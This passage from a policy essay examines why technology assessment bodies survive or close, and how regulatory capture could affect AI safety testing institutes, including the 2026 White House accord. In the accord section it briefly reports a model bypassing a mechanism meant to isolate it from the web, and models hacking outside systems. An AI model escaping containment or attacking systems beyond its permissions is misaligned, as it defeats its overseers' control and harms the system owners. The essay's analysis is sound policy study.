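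A simpler explanation is that OTA was easy to cut. Leaders who were asking every other agency to shrink needed to show that Congress would give something up, and few members would miss OTA. Only the board and committee leaders could request its studies, and no Republican had chaired a House committee for 40 years. According to OTA's supporters, the new chairs hardly knew the office. Its former director, John Gibbons, told Leary that OTA belonged to no one because it belonged to everyone.

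Congress then became used to working without OTA. In 2004 the House voted 252 to 115 against an amendment to rebuild some of OTA's capacity, according to SpaceRef's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004).

### The Danish Board of Technology, 2011–12

A new centre-left government took office in Denmark in October 2011. On 15 November, it and all the other parties in parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to the following year's research reserve. They would fund 3.5% of the increase by ending the Danish Board of Technology's annual grant of 10.5 million kroner.

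Three days later the directors of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment bodies told Danish MPs in an open letter that Denmark would cut itself off from international work in which its board had a leading role (EPTA, 2011). The letter did not change the outcome.

The board had the sort of founding law that supporters of statutory safeguards recommend. A 1995 Act let it choose its own tasks and methods and barred members of parliament from its governing board. But the Act left the budget to each year's finance bill. The research minister, Morten Østergaard, introduced a bill to repeal the Act on 1 February 2012, eleven weeks after the parties had agreed to withdraw the board's funding. The bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), gives the parties' deal as the reason for the repeal and does not criticize the board's work.

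Parliament passed the repeal, and on 20 June 2012 a private non-profit foundation replaced the board. EPTA says the foundation earns its own income through commercial activity and uses the proceeds for the common good. It kept the board's name and still aims to advise parliament, but a body that has to sell projects can't easily spend a year on a subject that no client wants to pay for.

The change of government created an opportunity for the closure, since new ministers had to negotiate a budget, but it does not explain why the parties that had just lost power, and had funded the board for ten years, also signed. Hennen and Nierling mention the board's lack of public profile and support. The ban on MPs kept politicians out of the board's work, but it may also have contributed to the closure, because no member of parliament lost a position when the board closed.

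### The Flemish institute, 2011–12

The parliament of Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, founded a technology assessment institute by decree in 2000 and later closed it in the middle of a term, with no change of government. The institute, known from 2008 as the Institute Society and Technology, had four to six researchers and a board of eight MPs and eight outside experts.

In November 2010 the parliament's leadership, its Bureau, asked a working group of politicians to review three small institutes attached to parliament, which dealt with technology, peace research and children's rights. According to EPTA, the Green representative walked out in May 2011, complaining that the group was prejudiced and had jumped to closing institutes. On 24 October the Bureau decided to end the technology institute's activities by 31 December 2012.

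The Bureau's stated reason was that parliament should not pay for research that others could do better. It suggested that a committee of MPs and scientists, like Catalonia's, could take over the advisory role, but parliament soon dropped the idea. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research to VITO, a technological research organisation, along with much of the budget and an offer of jobs for the staff. The analysts therefore moved from parliament to a body with closer ties to government and industry.

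*De- and Re-Institutionalizing Technology Assessment in Contemporary Knowledge-Based Economies* (Delvenne, Charlier and colleagues) suggests that politics mattered more than the official reason implies. Technology assessment in Flanders began in the 1980s as a concession to trade unions, after they and the Socialists attacked the government's plans for a high-tech economy. It still had stronger support on the left than on the right. But the Socialists were in the Flemish government when the Bureau made its decision, so hostility from the right can't be the full explanation.

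Publicity may better explain why the institute closed while others survived. Van Oudheusden (2013) found that the working group decided the institute's future in private, while the media paid far more attention to the other institutes under review. Both the peace institute and the children's rights office still exist. People will notice if an office that handles complaints about the treatment of children closes.

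### The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2025

The US executive branch dismissed all the members of one of its own expert bodies, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in a day. President Biden had ordered the board's creation in 2021 so that it could investigate major cyber incidents and recommend improvements. It began work in 2022 inside the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), with 20 members from government and the private sector. TechTarget's *Former CSRB members largely silent on dismissal* lists the board's three reports. The most prominent blamed a string of security failures at Microsoft for an attack in which Chinese hackers read US officials' email.

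On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, DHS's acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, signed a memo ending all memberships of the department's advisory committees "effective immediately". Nextgov/FCW's *DHS cyber review board cleaned out in Trump move* (2025) reported that this removed all non-government members of the department's cyber review board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American telephone networks and targeted people close to Trump.

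Huffman's stated reason was to eliminate "the misuse of resources". An unnamed senior official told TechTarget that the department would no longer tolerate committees that tried to undermine the president's agenda. Neither reason was specific to the cyber board, and nothing indicates that anyone in the White House objected to its findings. Most likely, the new administration removed its predecessor's appointees all at once, and this board's members were among them.

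Mark Green, the Republican who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, defended the decision on the grounds that a new president was assembling his team. That argument is fair for policy advisers but much weaker for investigators, who are useful largely because they will finish an inquiry whoever is in office.

At a hearing in February 2025, the nominee for deputy secretary of DHS said the department would restore the board "at the right time". MeriTalk reported that four Democratic senators were still asking for its return at the end of May. The board also had Republican critics, including Representative Andrew Garbarino, who worried that its structure had hindered its work.

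Legislators were proposing replacements well into 2026. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a board to investigate attacks by AI agents (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). Its five members could subpoena witnesses and would serve five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, after a series of technology outages (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

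A statute would stop an acting secretary from ending such a board by memo. It might not stop a president from dismissing the members, since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* left unclear how it applies to purely investigative bodies.

Huffman's memo also ended the memberships of DHS's AI Safety and Security Board, as Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported. The board had advised on the use of AI in services such as power and transport since spring 2024, and having the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic among its members did not protect it. In March 2025 DHS announced that it would abolish several of the emptied committees, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS terminates all advisory committee members*.

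Where these bodies sat visibly affected how they ended. OTA's opponents needed votes in both chambers and about six months, and they nearly lost. The Flemish institute had 14 months' notice, which was enough to find its researchers places elsewhere. The cyber board's members had no notice, and legislators had no vote on the matter.

### What carried the bodies that lasted

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) has worked through three changes of governing party since 1989. After the 2010 change, the new coalition government announced that it would abolish the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, a standing panel of experts that had advised ministers and the public since 1970. The commission closed the next year. POST carried on because the two Houses of Parliament funded it and ministers had no authority to end it.

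However, parliamentary funding protects a body only from the executive. OTA and the Flemish institute also depended on their parliaments, which closed them. Legislators sat on both boards, so giving politicians seats is not enough to protect a body either.

Hundreds of individual members had signed up for POST's work, and OTA had no comparable group. If POST closed, many of the people voting on its budget would lose work they used.

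In France, members of parliament write the reports of the assessment office, OPECST, themselves. The argument that others could do the same research defeated OTA and the Flemish institute, but it is much harder to use against OPECST, because a university that studies nuclear waste can't give a senator the authority to question the head of the nuclear industry.

The survival of Germany's office, TAB, is harder to explain. It produces long studies, as OTA did, and the Bundestag could end it by letting a five-year contract expire. Both main parties have held the chancellorship since 1990, and the Bundestag has kept funding TAB throughout. Every party group must agree to TAB's subjects, so each group has probably had some studies it wanted. The Bundestag also buys the work from an established research institute, which gives members who dislike public bodies less to object to.

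Outside parliament, the Dutch Rathenau Institute has lasted 40 years with the national academy as a buffer between it and the government, and South Korea's assessments are protected because the law requires them.

A body can also lose its role without anyone opposing it. In Wallonia, Belgium's French-speaking region, a science policy council took on technology assessment in 1994. Delvenne and colleagues report that it completed four studies and gave up the task in 2002, without ever receiving a formal request from the parliament or government it was meant to serve.

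| Body | Placement | Lifetime | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Goals Research Staff, US | Executive | 1969–1970 | Closed after one report |
| Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, UK | Arm's length | 1970–2011 | Closed by a new government |
| OTA, US | Parliament | 1974–1995 | Lost its funding, statute still in force |
| FAST, European Commission | Executive | 1978–early 1990s | Absorbed into a wider programme, then ended |
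| OPECST, France | Parliament | 1983– | Continues |
| Danish Board of Technology | Arm's length | 1986–2012 | Lost state funding, continues as a private foundation |
| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | Arm's length | 1986– | Continues |
| STOA, European Parliament | Parliament | 1987– | Continues |
| POST, UK | Parliament | 1989– | Continues |
| TAB, Germany | Parliament | 1990– | Continues |
| TA-SWISS | Arm's length | 1992– | Continues |
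| Institute of Technology Assessment, Austria | Arm's length | 1994– | Continues |
| Norwegian Board of Technology | Arm's length | 1999– | Continues |
| Institute Society and Technology, Flanders | Parliament | 2000–2012 | Closed, research moved to VITO |
| Technology assessments, South Korea | Executive | 2003– | Continue |
| Cyber Safety Review Board, US | Executive | 2022–2025 | Lost its outside members |
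| AI Security Institute, UK | Executive | 2023– | Renamed in 2025, moved in 2026 |
| AI testing centre, US Commerce Department | Executive | 2023– | Renamed in 2025 and 2026, reportedly told to pause public reports |
| AI Safety and Security Board, US | Executive | 2024–2025 | Lost its members |
| AI Safety Institute, South Korea | State research institute | 2024– | Continues |

Most of the executive bodies in the table have been short-lived, but comparing them with parliamentary offices isn't quite fair. Governments create many temporary units that nobody expects to last, while parliaments set up an assessment office only after years of argument.

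### How often public agencies close

Political scientists have studied closures across far larger groups of agencies. Herbert Kaufman made the first well-known count in the 1970s. He found that 148 of a sample of 175 US federal agencies from 1923 still existed in 1973. Only 15% had closed, and his book helped spread the idea that government agencies are practically immortal.

David Lewis challenged that idea by tracking agencies from their creation, which let him include those that were soon abolished. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, reported that 62% of US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated by the end of that period. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* gives the same article's count as 251 out of 426, or 59%. Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes, and that the risk rose when an agency's opponents came to power.

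Kaufman and Lewis differ in large part because they defined an agency's death differently, which Libgober (2020) calls the key difficulty in the debate. If an agency loses its legal identity but its staff do the same work in a new one, Kaufman tends to count it as surviving, while Lewis, whose approach is more formal, counts it as ended.

There is also some American evidence that distance from the president helps an agency survive. In a later article, *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2004), Lewis argued that agencies Congress had insulated from presidential control lasted longer than others. But he lists OTA among the bodies that Congress ended in the mid-1990s. No US body was better insulated from the president, and that did not protect OTA from Congress.

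Daniel Carpenter and Lewis argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* (2004) that an agency's risk of being closed rises and then falls as it ages. This pattern fitted data from the same period better than the steady decline predicted by an older theory. In their model, politicians close an agency only after learning enough about it to judge. A new agency is fairly safe because nobody knows yet whether it works. The risk grows as evidence comes in, then falls for agencies that have been judged to work.

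Their model also predicts that governments close fewer agencies when deficits are high, if closing one costs money up front. This gives small expert bodies little protection. Closing OTA cost about 28% of one year's budget, and Denmark set aside 4.5 million kroner to close a board that had received 10.5 million a year, so both governments could recover the cost within six months.

In *The Politics of Agency Death*, Oliver James and colleagues examine what happened from 1989 to 2012 to Britain's executive agencies, which run services for ministries. They report that ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, particularly those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be closed. This qualifies the lesson from Flanders. Publicity may protect a body that has its own supporters, but it can also make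 ministers more likely to close a body that their predecessors created.

### What a yearly risk adds up to

A small yearly risk of closure becomes a large one over the life of an institution. If a body has a chance h of closing in any year, its chance of lasting n years is (1 − h)ⁿ. At a risk of 4% a year, its chance of lasting ten years is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%.

Lewis's totals imply a yearly risk of closure of roughly 4%. His agencies began at different times, so some had 50 years to close and others only a few. If they had started at a steady pace and all had faced the same yearly risk, a risk of 4% to 4.5% would have ended about 60% of them by 1997. The same reasoning gives a yearly risk of only about 0.3% for Kaufman's agencies.

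The technology assessment bodies fall in between. The eleven in the table that worked with a parliament or at arm's length have existed for about 347 years in total, and three have closed or lost their public status, a rate of 0.9% a year.

| Yearly risk | Based on | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Kaufman's agencies | 99% | 97% | 94% | 91% |
| 0.9% | Eleven technology assessment bodies | 96% | 91% | 83% | 76% |
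| 4% | Lewis's agencies | 82% | 66% | 44% | 29% |

The closure rate in the middle row is probably too low. It is based on only three closures, and bodies that failed early are easier to overlook. Adding the Walloon council alone would raise the rate to 1.1%.

The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year, but neither Lewis's findings on turnover nor his work with Carpenter supports that. Suppose that a body's average annual risk of 4% is really 2% in ordinary years and 12% in the year after a change of government, which happens once every five years. Its chance of lasting a decade is still about 66%, but two of the ten years account for 60% of the risk. Such a body would benefit from having a published record, and people in every party who use its work, before the election.

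If Lewis's rate applied to the UK's AI Security Institute, which was three years old in November 2026, the institute would have about a 75% chance of lasting to ten years. The rate could easily be too low for a young body that a minister can close without legislation. But the institute has already outlasted the Conservative government that created it, and its budget is growing.

### Surviving in name

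A government can close a body, which is the easiest outcome to count, but it can also rename it, move it to a new host, or keep it open while stopping it from doing its original job. These changes can happen separately. When the Flemish institute took a new name in 2008, its work for parliament continued. When its research moved to VITO four years later, many of the same people could go on studying technology, but parliament lost its own adviser. The Danish board lost its public grant but kept its name.

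The UK institute has changed its name and host but kept most of its function, except for its work on bias. South Korea's institute has changed less. It opened under a conservative president in November 2024 and kept its name, host and testing role after the opposition won the presidency the following June. A law that came into force in 2026 now supports it.

The US centre is the hardest to classify. A researcher would count two closures in three years if each new name meant a new agency, but none if the only test were whether the government still had a testing centre. Neither count includes the reported instruction to pause public reports, which changed what Congress and the public could learn from the centre more than either change of name did.

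## Capture by industry and by political sponsors

A testing body can come to favour the companies it tests without anyone being bribed, even if it keeps its name, budget and legal protections. If testers learn most of what they know about a model from its developer, and hope to work there one day, they may come to see weak safeguards as normal. Political sponsors can also push testers to go easy on a company. Ministers who have promised voters jobs at a company's new data centre will not welcome a report that the company's model is dangerous.

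### Stigler's argument

In 1971 George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and designed and run for the industry's benefit. Many economists had assumed that governments regulate industries to protect the public. The state can do things for companies that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. Stigler's examples include load limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucking had begun to take business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one.

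On this account, voters put up with such rules because each voter loses very little and would have to spend time finding out about the loss. The industry stands to gain a lot, so it offers a political party "votes and resources", including campaign donations. An industry does less well against organised opponents. Vets, for example, won licensing laws later in states with a lot of livestock, where farmers were their main customers and had reason to resist higher fees. Stigler admitted that his statistics on licensing were not robust.

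People now cite George Stigler's article on economic regulation as the source of the idea of "regulatory capture", though Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase there. Stigler thought it pointless to lecture regulators about the public interest. He thought they would behave differently only if their political support changed and their careers no longer depended on helping the industry. If he was right, moving an AI safety body to a new host will help only if it changes who can reward or punish the body's staff.

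### When may anyone infer capture?

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. Stigler advised researchers to infer a law's purpose from who gained from it. But nearly every law benefits somebody, so the fact that a group gained is weak evidence of capture.

Writers have also repeatedly cited an 1892 letter as evidence that the railways captured the Interstate Commerce Commission. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the commission. He expected the commission to come round to the "business and railroad view of things" as it got older. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome predicted.

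Carpenter and Moss would accept a claim of capture from someone who can:

- say what the public interest requires, in terms that others could prove wrong
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry set out to cause this, and did enough to explain an appreciable part of the change

Few claims of capture meet Carpenter and Moss's definition. Their best American example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which restricted entry to the airline business, and even there they find the industry's role hard to prove. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of their book, calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, but they think wrongly identifying capture is currently the more common mistake.

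Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, an industry makes a regulator less useful, but the public is still better off with the regulator than without it. Under strong capture, the public would do better with no regulation or with a completely new regulator. In the book's conclusion, they suspect that strong capture is far less common than weak capture.

Stigler worried mostly about industries getting rules made against their competitors. Carpenter and Moss think recent cases more often involve "corrosive capture", in which companies get rules or enforcement weakened. An AI safety body that makes no rules is mainly at risk of corrosive capture. Its testers might run fewer tests, soften a summary or publish late. Strong capture of a tester would mean its assurances were so unreliable that hospitals and banks would make safer choices without them.

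### Four routes to capture

A drug company has more information about its drug than anyone else does. In 2009 Germany's institute for assessing treatments, IQWiG, examined the antidepressant reboxetine and found that Pfizer had left many trials unpublished. Pfizer at first would not supply the missing data. IQWiG's draft report said that, because of the missing data, there was no proof the drug helped. Pfizer then handed over most of the data. IQWiG's researchers reported in the *BMJ* in 2010 that data on 74% of the patients had never been published, and that the drug was ineffective overall and potentially harmful.

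An AI developer has at least as much control. It can decide which version of a model testers see, for how long, and whether they can examine the model's inner workings or only its answers.

**Staff.** An official who hopes to work for a company has a reason to please it. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But future employers can also reward strictness. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi found that more people left US banking regulators for the private sector when enforcement was intense, apparently because banks wanted people who understood demanding rules. AI companies might likewise want to hire testers known for finding serious flaws.

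Regulators tend to adopt the views of people they admire, meet socially or see as members of their own group. James Kwak calls this "cultural capture" in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book. It may matter a good deal in AI, where many government testers and company safety researchers trained in the same field and read the same papers. Under the stricter test, a shared outlook counts as capture only if the industry deliberately cultivated it, though the public could be served just as badly if nobody did.

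In some economic models, regulators want to serve the public but back down because an industry threatens political or legal retaliation. A company can also pressure the politicians who fund them. Such pressure can work without changing the staff's minds, so honest experts with no industry contacts are still exposed to it.

### Health agencies whose findings cost companies money

Health technology assessment is the systematic evaluation of the medical, social, ethical and economic implications of treatments, according to *Health Technology Assessment in Osteoporosis*. Health services and insurers use it to decide what to pay for, so an unfavourable finding can destroy a product's market. The Office of Technology Assessment's reports seldom affected sales so directly. Health agencies are therefore a better guide than the Office to what happens when testers threaten an industry's income.

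In 1978, Congress created the National Center for Health Care Technology inside the US federal health department. The centre advised Medicare on whether to cover particular treatments. The American Medical Association argued that doctors should make such judgements themselves, and medical device makers also objected. The centre lost its funding in 1981, and a smaller office took over advising Medicare.

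*Federal Policy toward Health Care Technology* says that the doctors' association and other outside groups worked hard and effectively to undermine parts of the centre's programme. But it concludes that this opposition does not fully explain the centre's closure or its earlier performance. The new Reagan administration was also cutting domestic spending. The pressure fell on the centre's political sponsors, and its place inside the executive did not protect it from the cuts.

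**The Agency for Health Care Policy and Research, United States.** Congress created a larger agency in 1989, again inside the health department. In December 1994 one of its expert panels published guidelines advising most patients with acute low back pain to try other treatments before surgery. The panel found little evidence for spinal fusion, an operation that joins bones in the spine. Surgeons feared that Medicare and private insurers would stop paying for it.

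The North American Spine Society, the surgeons' professional group, attacked the panel's methods. One surgeon founded a patients' organisation that lobbied against the whole agency, and a manufacturer of spinal screws went to court but failed to block publication. A 2003 study in *Health Affairs*, quoted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, describes "active efforts to get it defunded".

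These efforts coincided with the Republican budget cuts of 1995 that closed the Office of Technology Assessment. The Incidental Economist's *The strange tale of back pain and AHCPR* describes the guidelines as the agency's main offence, but Republicans also associated the agency with President Clinton's failed health care reform. Congress kept the agency but cut its budget by about a fifth, and in 1996 the agency stopped writing guidelines. It still paid outside centres to review evidence but left the recommendations to others.

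Richard Deyo, a doctor who defended the guidelines, blamed a "well-organized letter writing campaign to Congress" for the end of that work, according to Dynamic Chiropractic. The publication's readers also had an interest, since the guidelines had recommended spinal manipulation for some patients. Even so, this case comes closer than most to passing Carpenter and Moss's test, because the surgeons' intentions are on record and the agency did retreat. It is less clear how much of the retreat the surgeons caused.

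**IQWiG, Germany.** IQWiG belongs to a private foundation and gets its money from a levy within the public health insurance system rather than from the government's budget. Its main client is the committee of insurers, doctors and hospitals that decides what public insurance covers. IQWiG's first director, Peter Sawicki, quickly made enemies. After the institute found no proof that newer, more expensive insulins were better for people with type 2 diabetes, the committee restricted payment for them in 2006, and manufacturers cut their prices.

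A centre-right coalition took office in October 2009 and promised to review how the institute worked. In January 2010 the foundation's board, which included a representative of the health ministry, decided not to renew Sawicki's contract. An audit had criticised his expenses, including the cost of his company car. Sawicki's supporters alleged that the expenses were a pretext and that politicians had removed him to please the drug industry.

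Later events do not fit that allegation very well. The board replaced him with Jürgen Windeler, another strict advocate of evidence-based medicine, who came from the insurers' medical advisory service. From January 2011, a new law required companies to submit evidence on the added benefit of almost every new drug. IQWiG did much of the assessment, and insurers used the results to negotiate prices. The same coalition therefore gave the institute more influence over prices, even if some coalition members had wanted the director gone.

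England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), as it is now called, is an arm's-length body that advises the National Health Service on which treatments are worth their cost. In its first major appraisal, in 1999, NICE advised against using the flu drug Relenza the coming winter. The chairman of the manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, warned that the company might move its research abroad, but ministers accepted the advice. A year later, after the company had supplied more data, NICE recommended the drug for people at high risk of complications. Some doctors thought the new evidence was too weak to justify the change, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether NICE was responding to evidence or pressure.

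Ministers later bypassed NICE. Newspapers and patients' groups campaigned against its rejection of expensive cancer drugs, and from 2011 the government ran a separate Cancer Drugs Fund to pay for many of them. The fund had spent £1.27 billion by 2016. Ajay Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2017 that only 18 of the 47 uses it covered had been shown to extend patients' lives.

In December 2025, under threat of American tariffs on medicines, the UK agreed to raise the most that NICE normally considers acceptable to pay for an extra year of healthy life from £30,000 to £35,000. More drugs would now pass, although NICE's experts had not changed their view of any drug.

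In all four cases the decisive pressure went through politicians or governing boards. The two American agencies, both inside the executive, lost money and functions. The two bodies at arm's length kept both, although one lost its director and the other had its standard changed from above. Four cases from three countries can't establish that being at arm's length made the difference. These two bodies may instead have been protected by German insurers and British health managers, who had to pay for the drugs and so had a strong interest in strict assessments. They were in the position of Stigler's livestock farmers. Companies that buy AI models, and the insurers who cover them, might one day defend a strict AI tester for the same reason, but few of them depend on such a tester yet.

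### Voluntary access and company agreements

There is still little research on capture in AI policy. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which issues policymakers considered, 13 mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that capture would leave regulation missing or weak, which Carpenter and Moss would call corrosive capture. Because the interviews record what experts believe, they can help researchers decide where to look for capture, but they don't show that it has happened.

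The most obvious route to capture for the UK's AI Security Institute is control of information. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe the institute as dependent on the goodwill of the leading companies. In autumn 2026 it went 17 days without access to new models, reportedly at the White House's request, which shows that a company's goodwill can depend on another government's wishes.

The UK government has also signed agreements with companies whose models its institute tests. On 14 February 2025, the day Peter Kyle renamed the institute, the government announced a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July Kyle signed another with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It covered the use of AI in government and possible investment in British data centres, and OpenAI promised to share more technical information with the institute. Neither memorandum was legally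 binding.

Combining these subjects may have helped the institute get information. It also means that a company annoyed by a test result can complain to a minister who wants its investment. No public evidence shows that this has happened, or that the institute has softened a result for OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute has found serious weaknesses in both companies' safeguards. But a company's consent may affect which tests the institute runs, and outsiders can't tell which tests were never run.

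The institute's December 2025 agreement with Google DeepMind involved more shared research. The company promised access to its models, data and ideas, and the two planned joint publications. Such work can improve testing methods, but it also gives government researchers a professional reason to stay on good terms with a company they examine.

Bias would be harder to recognise than it is in medicine, even if outsiders could compare all the results. A finding that a drug does not work is bad for its manufacturer, but a finding that a model is unusually good at hacking is both a warning and evidence to customers and investors that the model is powerful. Leniency would be easier to recognise in findings about safeguards, because a company gains nothing from a report that its protections are easy to break.

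Companies have also lobbied for the government bodies that test them. In October 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and dozens of other organisations urged Congress to write the US AI Safety Institute into law, which would have given it a firmer claim to funding. More money would strengthen a testing body by letting it buy its own computing power and pay specialists better. But in March 2025 OpenAI also asked the White House to protect companies from state AI laws in return for voluntarily sharing their models with the federal government. A well-funded federal centre would make that exchange easier to defend, and might leave companies facing fewer binding rules overall.

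### Staff from the laboratories

People who know how to test advanced models often learned at the companies that build them. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the UK institute. Geoffrey Irving, who became its research director in 2024, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical talent even though it pays less than the private sector. Staff members' willingness to accept lower pay is some evidence of public spirit, but the pay gap also gives them a financial reason to move to a company after a few years.

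People have moved in the other direction as well. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. That October Rishi Sunak, who had founded the UK institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The watchdog that reviews former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for them, and he said he would give his pay to charity. Nothing indicates that either favoured a future employer while in office, but serving officials can see from such moves which companies might later hire them.

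A government could require testers to wait about a year after testing a company before working for it. That would reduce the temptation to go easy on a possible future employer, but some specialists would refuse the government job because of it. The government could also bar testers from working on their former employers' models, though in a small team the person barred may be the only one who understands a particular kind of attack.

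Hiring from one company also creates a political risk. The White House reportedly pushed Collin Burns out of the US centre over a past job at Anthropic. If officials remove people because of where they used to work, a body may end up with staff who suit its current sponsor but know less about the models.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls work, and a committee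 of independent directors oversees them all.

None of the four layers involves the government's own testing centre, and the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards for AI safety. The accord mentions that laws might eventually make sense, but if they are passed, companies will already have had a large part in deciding what counts as good practice.

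Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that the six companies already followed several of the recommended practices. These had not always worked. OpenAI had disclosed that, before a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a model bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report from the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is true, more internal monitoring would help only if executives acted on its findings.

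Critics can also point to money. In 2025, some of the biggest individual donations to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports Trump, came from people who run or invest in AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave a combined $25 million. Brockman signed the accord for the company. This is the kind of payment Stigler described, but a donation followed by a policy the donor welcomes does not prove that the donation caused the policy. The donors may have given because Trump already opposed regulation.

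Carpenter and Moss's test helps separate what is known from what is alleged. On the public interest, a critic could cite a September poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. The companies could reply that strict rules would deprive those people of useful products.

There is better evidence of a policy shift earlier in the year. A draft executive order that leaked in May would have given the government 90 days to review advanced models before release. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that the order Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days. Citing a consultant, it says he had delayed the stricter version after objections from the industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. The consultancy EY mentions concerns from both industry and White House officials. O'Brien (2026),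 in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, attributes the delay to Trump's own concerns about the policy.

Companies apparently pressed for a weaker order and got one, but it is unclear whether they changed the president's mind. The industry was also divided. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to slow the development of the most advanced models and told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Capture is a plausible explanation for the light rules, but it remains an allegation.

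### Can testers do without the companies?

Defenders of close ties reply that a tester that keeps its distance from developers will know too little to be useful. The developer has the model, its training records and many of the people who understand it. Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a way through them, and that probably would not have happened without months of cooperation. Reiss (2014) makes a similar point about regulators in general. Calling a close relationship "capture" condemns it from the start and obscures what the public may gain from the industry's information and cooperation.

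Carpenter and Moss's idea of weak capture partly supports this reply. If close ties make testers slightly too gentle but let them find dozens of faults nobody else would have found, the public still benefits. The argument is less convincing when people rely on the overall verdict. If a hospital buys a model because government testers seemed satisfied, and the testers played down its worst fault, the other faults they found will not help the hospital much.

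Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, rejects the bargain for military systems. When the UK institute announced a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory in 2025, Khlaaf (2025) warned against superficial checks that would clear AI systems for use before they were ready, and called for evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Insulating evaluators only from companies would not be enough, because a defence ministry that has already decided to buy a model may want a favourable result as much as the seller does.

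A testing body that needs a company's help can still disclose the terms on which it gets it. It could publish its agreements with the company, say how long it had each model and which tests the company refused, and note any staff who had worked there. It could also follow IQWiG's handling of reboxetine and report that it could not confirm a model's safety because the developer had withheld information. That would give developers a reason to cooperate even if the body had no legal right of access. It would have been less effective in September 2026, when the companies could say that the White House had asked them to wait.

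## How far technology assessment history applies to AI testing

The history of technology assessment may be a poor guide to testing AI models. Most assessment offices worked from published research and interviews, so they never had to argue with a company over withheld data. When Pfizer held back trial data from Germany's IQWiG, the institute could say so and refuse to confirm that the drug worked. The history is also weaker evidence about where to put an AI safety body than the number of countries involved suggests.

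### What a few cases can show

Six of the technology assessment bodies worked with a parliament, and two of them closed. Five worked at arm's length, and one of them lost its public status. Chance could easily produce this result, even though it seems to favour distance from parliament. A random draw of three of these eleven bodies would include at least two parliamentary ones 58% of the time.

Counting one forgotten body removes the difference between the two groups. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez mention a technology assessment centre in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, which the state government decided to stop funding in 2003. The centre was a public foundation, so it belongs with the arm's-length bodies, and including it gives each group two failures in six. Cruz-Castro and Sanz-Menéndez also complain that most case studies cover only countries where technology assessment took hold,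 which makes it hard to tell what those countries had that others lacked.

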